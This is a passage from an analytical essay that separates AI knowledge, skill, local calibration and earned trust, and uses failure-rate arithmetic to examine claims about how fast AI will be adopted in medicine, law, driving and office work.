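But even if Stanley and Williamson are right, it doesn't follow that declarative knowledge and procedural skill are the same. They accept that a pianist who loses her arms still knows how to play the piano, yet she lacks procedural skill as defined here, which requires repeated success. Their theory is about knowing how to do something, which doesn't require being able to do it.

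Their theory also would not change how people learn. Even if knowing how to swim is knowledge of a fact, nobody can fully acquire that fact from a book, and the learner still has to get into the water. Similarly, an AI system that lacks a skill needs a place to practice with reliable scoring. Collecting more documents can fill other gaps in its knowledge but will do little to teach it the skill.

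The distinction between knowledge and skill is weakest when the work means following written steps and the result is easy to check. An agent that has read a good procedure for converting a file can carry it out, and may do so correctly every time. The distinction is much stronger for interviewing patients, which the models in the British trial did badly despite their medical knowledge.

### The objection that calibration is knowledge of local numbers

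On one view, local calibration is just declarative knowledge of facts about a place. For example, one in seven patients who arrive with chest pain at the physician's new hospital is having a heart attack, and somebody can write that rate down and tell her on her first day. If this view is right, a system that lacks local calibration only needs such facts added to its prompt.

For a single base rate, the objection is mostly right. But someone can know the number without using it. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often neglect a base rate they have just been told. The physician might have the knowledge without the calibration, reciting "one in seven" correctly but still judging her patients as she did at her old hospital.

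The reverse also happens. An experienced nurse may have an accurate sense of which patients on her ward are likely to get worse, without being able to state any of the rates. A model's local training may likewise have adjusted hundreds of relationships between signs and outcomes that nobody has written down, and a doctor could not learn them by reading the adjusted weights.

Calibration can also disappear when a hospital's patients change, even though every dated fact the model learned is still true.

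### The objection that trust is only observed reliability

Earned trust may just be measured skill and calibration, in which case listing it separately counts the same thing twice. A track record consists of observations of how well a system works. If people knew exactly how often a self-driving car crashed, they would seem to need nothing else to decide whether to rely on it.

This is a fair description of what people want from a track record, but the record and what it measures can change independently. Suppose two companies run identical driving software, and only one publishes its crashes and mileage. Their cars are equally safe, but only the company that publishes has given outsiders good reason to rely on its cars. If the other company releases its records, outsiders will have better reason to rely on its cars too, even though the cars haven't changed.

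Different people can have different evidence about the same system. A developer may have run ten million simulated trips, while a city official has seen only a press release. The car has one crash rate in a given set of conditions, but the developer and the official are justified in trusting it to very different degrees. Training the car further would not close that gap, but giving the official access to the data might, as might a test by someone the official has reason to believe.

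The objection has some basis, since knowledge, skill and calibration all concern how well a system performs, while earned trust concerns what other people can show about its performance.

### What a factory learns

The surgeons' results suggest that some skill belongs to a person and her team jointly. In a factory, much of the skill may not belong to any of the staff. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a car assembly plant that made nearly 200,000 cars a year in several hundred operations. Each time the total number of cars built rose tenfold, the average defect rate halved.

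When the plant added a second shift, the new shift started with a defect rate below the first shift's, according to Lester Picker's summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. If the earlier improvement had been in the first workers' skills and memories, the new workers would have had to begin again. Absences raised defects only a little. The operations that caused the most trouble on one shift also tended to cause the most on the other during the same period, although different people were doing them.

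Levitt and colleagues concluded that the plant's workers were important in passing on knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves. For example, if a worker reports that a door seal keeps slipping, an engineer can change the clamp that holds the seal, and a worker who has never heard of the problem will then fit it correctly. Some of the second shift's good start may have come from the first shift's advice and training, but advice alone would not explain why the same operations gave trouble on both shifts.

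### What users learn about a tool

An AI system's users learn in the same way, and none of the four questions about the system covers what they learn. Suppose a sepsis tool raises 100 alarms a week and 20 are right. Forty of the alarms are for patients who have just had surgery, and only two of those are right. Nurses who notice this can check the other 60 patients first, and 18 of those alarms, or 30%, will be right. The tool now does more good than in its first week, but its weights, ranking of patients and percentages have not changed.

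This learning comes from deployment but isn't part of the AI, so copying the model to another hospital doesn't transfer it. An update can also make it obsolete. If the next version handles surgical patients well, nurses who have learned to leave alarms for those patients until last will respond late to alarms that are now correct. Improving the model may therefore make the hospital's use of it worse until the nurses notice the change.

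What the nurses gained fits within the four kinds. They have learned a fact (alarms after surgery are usually wrong) and a skill (dividing their attention among alarms), and they may also have gained a well-founded sense of when to trust the tool. It is better to keep the four kinds than to add a fifth, and to ask in each case who has acquired them. The model, the nurse and the hospital can each have knowledge and skill, and one can gain without the others gaining.

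Who learns the lesson also affects how soon the next user can benefit from it. If the nurses write a rule for surgical patients, a second hospital can read it before buying the tool, though it should still check that the rule holds for its own patients. A surgical team that has learned to work around an AI's slow responses without discussing it has no instructions to pass on. New teams will have to practice, though they may be able to use recorded cases.

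Much also depends on what users already know. The medical students in the rheumatology trial, for example, got far more from a model than the British volunteers did. A developer can partly make up for users' inexperience by building a system that asks better questions, so users may need less experience as models improve.

### Licenses and liability

A license is a legal permission, which an authority usually bases on evidence of knowledge and skill. It lets a patient rely on a doctor without looking into her record. But the permission and the evidence don't always go together. Choudhry and colleagues noted in 2005 that the American Board of Internal Medicine required periodic exams only of doctors it had first certified in or after 1990. Doctors certified earlier kept valid certificates even if they had forgotten much of what they once knew. Utah let Doctronic renew prescriptions before the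 system had much of a record.

Licensing therefore does not belong among the four kinds. A system could have an excellent track record and still be illegal to use, and more cases would not change that unless the legislature or a regulator responded to them. A track record can lead fairly directly to permission where the law sets a clear standard of evidence, as the FAA's rules for twin-engine airliners do, but without such a standard the delay is political.

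Liability, which determines who pays for harm, is closer to trust because it can partly replace it. Suppose each serious error by a diagnostic tool costs $500,000. A hospital with little evidence about the tool might still buy it if the developer agreed to pay for every error. The price of this cover would also indicate how often the developer expects errors. At $100 a case, it would presumably expect fewer than one serious error in 5,000 cases, since at a higher rate it would lose money.

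But the offer shows only what the developer believes, and the developer may be wrong or go bankrupt before it has to pay. Compensation also does little for a patient who has died. So a promise to pay can give a hospital a reason to start using a tool, but a doctor can't tell from that promise whether to follow the tool's advice about a particular patient.

### Where the lines blur

Earned trust is the most distinct of the four kinds, because evidence about a system can grow or disappear while the system stays the same. Knowledge and skill are clearly distinct in surgery and in talking with patients, but less clearly so in office work that good instructions can guide from beginning to end.

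Local calibration is the hardest of the four kinds to keep separate. Sometimes it is just a number that someone can put in a prompt, and sometimes it merges with skill. Cursor's Tab feature, for example, gained skill by learning to make better estimates about a particular group of users. Classifying that gain matters less than knowing that Tab's developers needed those users' responses to get it.

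## Arguments about the speed of AI that confuse the four kinds

AI takes different lengths of time to gain knowledge, skill, local calibration and earned trust, and each can be roughly estimated from a few numbers. People who argue about how long AI will take to gain experience usually have only one length of time in mind.

### A simple timing model

- Knowledge takes as long as it takes to read the documents that state it.
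- Skill takes the number of practice attempts times the length of each attempt, divided by the number of copies that practice at once. Somebody has to build the exercises first.
- Local calibration takes the number of local cases needed divided by the cases per day, plus the outcome lag.
- Earned trust takes the number of clean cases needed divided by the cases per day, plus the outcome lag.

A new guideline of 50,000 words takes a doctor more than three hours to read and a model less than a minute. If a skill takes 10,000 half-hour attempts to learn, one person needs about two and a half years of full-time work, but the attempts take five hours when split between a thousand copies of a model.

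Calibration and trust have the same formula but very different inputs. A large hospital can estimate its rate of a common condition from about 140 patients, and it can use old records, for which the outcome lag has already passed. Trust requires a track record of thousands or millions of cases that the system itself has handled or at least made predictions about.

By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 cases without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000. The table adds 30 days for outcomes to become known.

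| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Cases per day | Days to collect them | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 (one site) | 300 | 330 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 (100 sites) | 3 | 33 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10,000 (100 sites) | 3,000 | about 8 years |

Seeing a hundred times as many cases per day shortens the first wait only to a tenth of its length, because the lag stays the same. Going from 100 sites to 1,000 would save less than three more days. For the rarer failure, nearly all of the wait is time spent accumulating cases, so the lag hardly matters.

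The four waits can overlap. A hospital that runs a silent trial collects local cases and a track record at the same time, so the total wait is closer to the longest of the four than to their sum.

#### If the developer replaces the model every two months

Suppose a new version arrives every 60 days and the old version's record doesn't count as evidence about the new one. At a single site, people will know the outcomes of only the first 30 days' cases when a version is replaced. Those 3,000 cases are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000. With 100 sites, people can rule out one in 10,000 on day 33, which leaves 27 days to use the version before it is replaced.

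No version will be shown to have a failure rate below one in 10 million. Each will have about 300,000 cases with known outcomes when it is retired, so even if none of them failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would be one in 100,000. If outcomes take more than 60 days to become known, a version is retired before anyone knows how its first decision turned out.

Old records usually count for something, though. Suppose people treat each case from the previous version as worth 0.9 of a new one, each case from the version before that as worth 0.81, and so on. The total record then levels off at ten times what one version collects, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With 600,000 cases per version, that is 6 million, a fifth of what they need. A developer could instead build an excellent record by not updating the model for eight years, but its customers would then be using a very old model.

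### "The model passed the exam, so it is ready"

GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. Anyone who concludes from this that AI can practice law is assuming that the exam covers what a lawyer needs and that a model which passes is in the same position as a person who passes.

The second assumption is weaker. Most people who take the bar exam have spent three years in law school. They can also interview a client, keep track of a task for weeks and notice when they are confused. The exam doesn't test these abilities, and hardly needs to when the candidates are human, but a model can pass without them. Medical training has a further safeguard even for people, since new doctors who have passed their exams still work under supervision for years.

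So the score supports a claim about declarative knowledge, but the conclusion also assumes skill and trust. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why this gap is easy to miss. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to score because it has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of court filings would change the profession far more, but that work is harder to score because it has no single right answer. They found the same problem in a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters gave "human-machine intelligence parity" a 95% chance by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, so they were only forecasting exam results.

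Passing the bar exam still rules out one way a model could fail, so a law firm can spend its testing time on the others. People who reject the argument sometimes go too far and conclude that the model would practice law badly, but if a bar score is weak evidence about legal practice, it doesn't support that conclusion either.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building the application and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. This is good advice, and such a trial takes weeks or months rather than decades. In April 2025 they described the benefits found in these trials as typically modest. That summary is now dated, because agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply.

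### "Self-driving cars took two decades, so other serious work will too"

The steps of this argument are:

1. Because crashes can kill people, the loop of driving, collecting data and improving the cars took more than two decades.
2. Errors in medicine, law and other consequential fields are also costly.
3. AI will therefore take decades in those fields too.

The first two steps are reasonable. The trouble is that the third treats the two decades as the time needed for one thing.

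In 2005 a robot car from Stanford won a 132-mile race across the Mojave Desert. By the end of 2010, Google's cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without the safety driver taking over. In 2015 one of them carried a blind man through Austin with nobody else in the car. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

By 2010, the cars could already drive well for a day. But a thousand miles without a failure can only rule out a failure rate worse than about one in 330 miles, while human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once in 4.8 million miles. Engineers spent much of the next decade on failures too rare to show up in a demonstration. Some of that work improved the cars' skill, because engineers had to find and fix the failures, and some of it was needed to prove the cars were safe. The same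 miles served both purposes, so nobody can divide the years neatly between them.

Local calibration probably took the least time, since Wayve's British model adapted to American roads within weeks and a company can prepare for several cities at once. Developers also spent some of the two decades waiting for better methods. Neural networks became good at recognizing objects in images only around 2012, and a field that starts now can use them from the first day.

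#### Why proof can take so long

A developer needs many cases to build a record, but without a record nobody will let it take many cases. A simple rule shows how slow this can be. Suppose a regulator allows a system only as many cases per year as would lead to one serious failure if the true failure rate were at its upper bound. After N clean cases the bound is 3/N, so the system may handle N/3 cases per year. The record therefore grows in proportion to its own size:

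N = N₀ × e^(t/3)

where N₀ is the number of clean cases at the start and t is the time in years. To go from 1,000 clean cases to 10 million takes 3 × ln(10,000), or about 28 years, even if the system never fails.

The same growth takes less than three years if the regulator accepts ten expected failures a year, and ten days if it accepts a thousand. The pace depends almost entirely on how many failures people will accept, and a more capable model doesn't change it unless its developer has other evidence to start from. For example, a simulation record that counted as a million clean cases would cut the 28 years to about seven.

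The comparison with driving therefore holds where a single failure is very serious and nobody can check the output before it takes effect. It is much weaker for legal drafting, because a lawyer can read a draft before she files it.

Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence than driving for some fields. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave in order to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these still use statistical techniques that are decades old, with a small number of hand-picked factors. They think safety is a major reason, since it is hard to anticipate how a complicated model will behave in every situation. More complicated models had existed for years, so on this explanation what was missing was trust. (Another possibility is that the complicated models predict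 such behavior hardly any better.)

### "Much knowledge is unwritten, so every organization must learn slowly"

The premises of this argument are true. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, and privacy rules and commercial secrecy limit what it shares, which means many organizations will have to teach a system separately. The conclusion is that progress will be slow.

The premises show that the learning has to be local, not that it has to be slow. If ten thousand companies each need three months to teach a system how they work, they can all do it in the same three months, just as companies already train their new employees in parallel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the writer Steven Byrnes asking how skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy so quickly. Patel adds that an AI system as capable as a person would fit in even faster, because it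 could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and take on what other copies had learned there.

The evidence is about local facts and local calibration, but the argument assumes that each organization must also build up skill and trust from nothing. Secrecy does make trust much slower to build. In the timing model, 100 sites that pool their results need 3 days of cases, while a site that keeps its results to itself needs 300 days. But hospitals can pool a track record without sharing any patient's file. They only have to publish how many cases the system handled and how many went wrong, using the same definition of "wrong". Pooling skill is harder, because developers need to train on the cases themselves.

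Some knowledge also doesn't exist yet anywhere in the organization, written or unwritten. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the historian Paul David on electric power, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise productivity much. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around the production line. They also had to change how they hired and trained people, and it took experiments across many industries to work out how.

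This part of the argument holds up best. The motors worked well enough, but the factories had to be rebuilt to use them. An office that works on computers has less to rebuild than a factory did, so the delay may be shorter this time. Once one company finds a good arrangement, others can copy it. But somebody has to find it first, and a better model can't predict how a company's own staff will respond to a new division of work.

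### "Models are held back because they do not learn on the job"

Patel made this argument in two essays in 2025. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with language models for his podcast. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any knowledge work.) He rated the models five out of ten at jobs like cleaning up transcripts, but thought the bigger problem was that they stayed at five. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong, which would teach nobody to play.

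Patel's argument has three premises: people are valuable at work mainly because they learn from feedback on the job, models can't do that, and it costs too much to train a model in advance for every small task peculiar to one workplace. The December essay illustrates the third premise with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel argues that another model would be needed for the next lab, because it prepares its slides differently, and another for the next small task.

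He concluded in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. In December he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, also thought the problem was a major bottleneck, according to Transformer.

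All of this supports a claim about skill, particularly local skill. It assumes that neither writing nor examples can convey the skill.

Patel's own experience suggests that some of it can. He found that when he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay himself and showed them to the model, its next suggestions improved, but the benefit was lost when the session ended. A user could save those paragraphs, with the corrections, and supply them at the start of every session. He also complained that Claude Code would undo an improvement he had worked out with it because its summary had left out the reason for the change. A code comment giving the reason would have helped.

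The saxophone comparison is also a little unfair, because each new student is a different person, while a model with the same notes starts from the same state every time. A teacher could try a thousand versions of the notes on the model and keep the one that worked best. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues more generally that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could provide most of the benefits of learning on the job. They can't convey what nobody can put into words, such as an editor's sense of timing.

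Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence. They disagree about how hard it will be to achieve by changing a model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that recent research may have brought it closer than people assume. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have started a company to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that a system must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, models will always have something left to learn from use after training in practice environments. The amount will vary by field, and in mathematics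 and programming it has been small enough that models do very well without learning on the job.

#### How well agents learned from experience in 2026

Three sets of tests from 2026 measured what agents gain from earlier tasks when their weights stay fixed and they can keep only notes, files or a record of past work.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that depend on things no model could know from pretraining. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent learned becomes wrong.

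They compared each agent with the same agent starting fresh on every question. The best one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the prompt, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. For example, if a fresh agent scored 40 out of 100, this would raise its score to about 55. Special memory software mostly didn't help. GPT-5.4 achieved 20.1% with its plain history and 8.6% with a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, which also cost more than three times as much to run. Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and keeping it even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

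*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, is a series of five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise each one once after feedback. It completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

Strict scoring makes those figures look worse than they are. An assignment passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, and the lists average about 27 items. A system with a 97% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, would pass only 44% of the time. A failure also counts against every later assignment in the series. After passing one assignment, Opus 5 passed the next between 66% and 85% of the time, with no steady decline toward the end. So its low completion rate comes largely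 from having to succeed five times in a row. The test doesn't show how much the agents' memories helped, because it included no runs with memory wiped between assignments.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Five agents worked through series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and history between problems, while another started fresh each time. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five experienced copies were still ahead. Experience had made the agents faster without reliably improving their final work. Most of the comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, but the early lead appeared in all five agents.

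So agents in late 2026 do learn on the job, but not very much, and Patel's second premise is now an exaggeration. He has changed his forecast more than his premises. In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build it. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He thought this would compress so much progress into one year that AI would equal the best experts in every field by 2030. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

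#### Learning on the job makes trust harder to earn

Patel's December essay also says that hiring people is risky because it is hard to tell who is good, and that companies could avoid this risk by copying an AI system they had already vetted. This works if the copies are identical, but they soon stop being identical if each learns from its own workplace, as Patel wants. The record of one copy is then weaker evidence about the others. A hundred sites that could have proved a system safe in 3 days by pooling their cases may each need 300 days of their own. If a copy changes every night, its own earlier record is also weaker evidence about the current version.

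A developer can limit the damage by letting a system learn only some things on the job, such as a client's preferences, and keeping the rest fixed. It could also collect what all the copies learn, train one new version on it every few months and test that version before release. But the conflict is real, and an argument that covers only skill leaves it out.

Patel also expects diminishing returns from deployment. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, and the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. This is plausible for ordinary skill but wrong for evidence about rare failures, because doubling the number of cases without a failure halves the upper bound on the failure rate, however many cases there already are.

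### "A thousand people could record every job in four months"

The most detailed argument that data will not hold AI back for long is *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI systems take over AI research and make progress faster and faster. The paper's argument about ordinary jobs has four steps.

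Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion. Its argument has four steps. First, today's training methods need far more examples than a person does, but AIs doing research inside a data center would find methods that need as few as people or fewer. Second, those methods would also work outside the data center, just as AlphaZero's learning method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is no use at Go. Third, the data would then be easy to get. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. For unusual or unique roles, a system would shadow the person doing the work, which takes longer. Fourth, companies would share their data or buy systems trained on it, because those that refused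 would lose to competitors.

The 2026 tests of continual learning do not refute this, because Forethought agrees that current systems learn inefficiently. Forethought also allows for some delay in the explosion itself. Today's models understand current AI methods partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about them, but no such material will exist for methods that AI has just invented. Forethought thinks such obstacles would probably at most double the time the explosion takes.

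If the first two steps are right, the recordings would supply knowledge and ordinary skill very quickly. The conclusion holds only if the system can also handle rare events and people have good reason to rely on it.

Three hundred years of recordings would capture some rare events but probably miss the rarest. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 230 days a year sees 4,600 a year, so a thousand doctors would record about 1.5 million visits in four months. An event that happens once in 10,000 visits would appear about 150 times, but one that happens once in 10 million would have an 86% chance of not appearing. The recordings can also miss seasonal events, because they all come from the same four months. If the cameras run from February to May, a thousand accountants will record no December year-end, and a thousand roofers in Florida will record no hurricane season.

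The outcome lag is harder to deal with. Recordings show what people decided, but often not whether they were right. If it takes 30 days to find out, about three quarters of the decisions will have known outcomes when the recording stops, but if it takes two years, as it can with a missed tumor, none will. A system trained on these recordings would learn to do what radiologists do, including their mistakes. Old records can help, because a hospital can look up what happened to patients it scanned in 2020, though only under the care they received.

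The recordings also give the AI no track record, because people did all the work in them. The AI can start building one only after training, but this need not take long. In the eight months of the year left after four months of recording, a system that handles 10,000 cases a day, with a 30-day lag before each outcome is known, would have about 2.1 million cases with known outcomes. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above one in 700,000. For bookkeeping, customer service and much programming, it is more evidence than employers usually ask for about a human worker. Forethought's estimate of a year is therefore not absurd for much of the work it covers, if the explosion happens as described.

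The estimate is weakest where the argument relies on competition. Pressure from competitors can force a company to use a system, but it doesn't lengthen the system's track record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis tool before anyone outside the company had checked it properly. Exclusive deals, which Forethought suggests for companies that want to protect their data, would also produce a separate system for each customer, and each system would need at least part of its own record. So AI could take over a job within a year without having earned the trust people place in it.

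### The waits that remain

Once we separate the four kinds, we can see that the wait varies enormously from job to job. The figures in this table are invented, but realistic enough to show what causes each delay.

| Job | Failure rate to rule out | Cases per day | Time to collect cases | Outcome lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering refund requests | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | under a day | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
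| Renewing prescriptions | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30 days | 90 days | 4 months |
| Reading mammograms | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 10 days | 2 years | 2 years |
| Drafting leases | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 30 days | 5 years | 5 years |
| Setting doses of a dangerous drug | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 | 8 years | 30 days | 8 years |

For mammograms and leases, almost all of the wait is outcome lag, which neither a better model nor more customers would shorten. Using an earlier sign of the outcome might shorten it. Hospitals could immediately give a more sensitive scan to some of the women whom the system cleared, and would learn about many of the missed tumors within weeks. The early sign has to predict the outcome well, or the hospitals will build a long record of something other than the outcome they care about.

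For the dangerous drug, the delay comes from waiting for cases, and adding more hospitals would shorten it. Evidence from design and testing would also shorten it if engineers understand the possible failures well enough. But more hospitals won't help if the worst failures come from a shared cause, such as a network outage that stops every copy of the AI at once.

Experiments on whole societies are slower than anything in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of economic policy. A government can't run a hundred tax systems on the same population at once, and it may take years to see the effects of one.

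These limits would apply even to a system that already had all the knowledge and skill the job required, so confusing the four kinds leads to mistakes in both directions. People who see a model diagnose hard cases better than doctors may expect hospitals to hand over diagnosis next year, and then blame bureaucracy for a delay that is partly due to waiting for patient outcomes. Others may conclude from the delay that the model can't do the work, and be unprepared when it turns out that it can.

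The two mistakes also waste money in different ways. Suppose a health ministry wants AI to read mammograms and believes that the systems lack skill. It will pay for better models and wait for them. If two years of follow-up are missing instead, the ministry should start a silent trial now and link it to the national cancer registry, because each year of delay adds a year to the wait.
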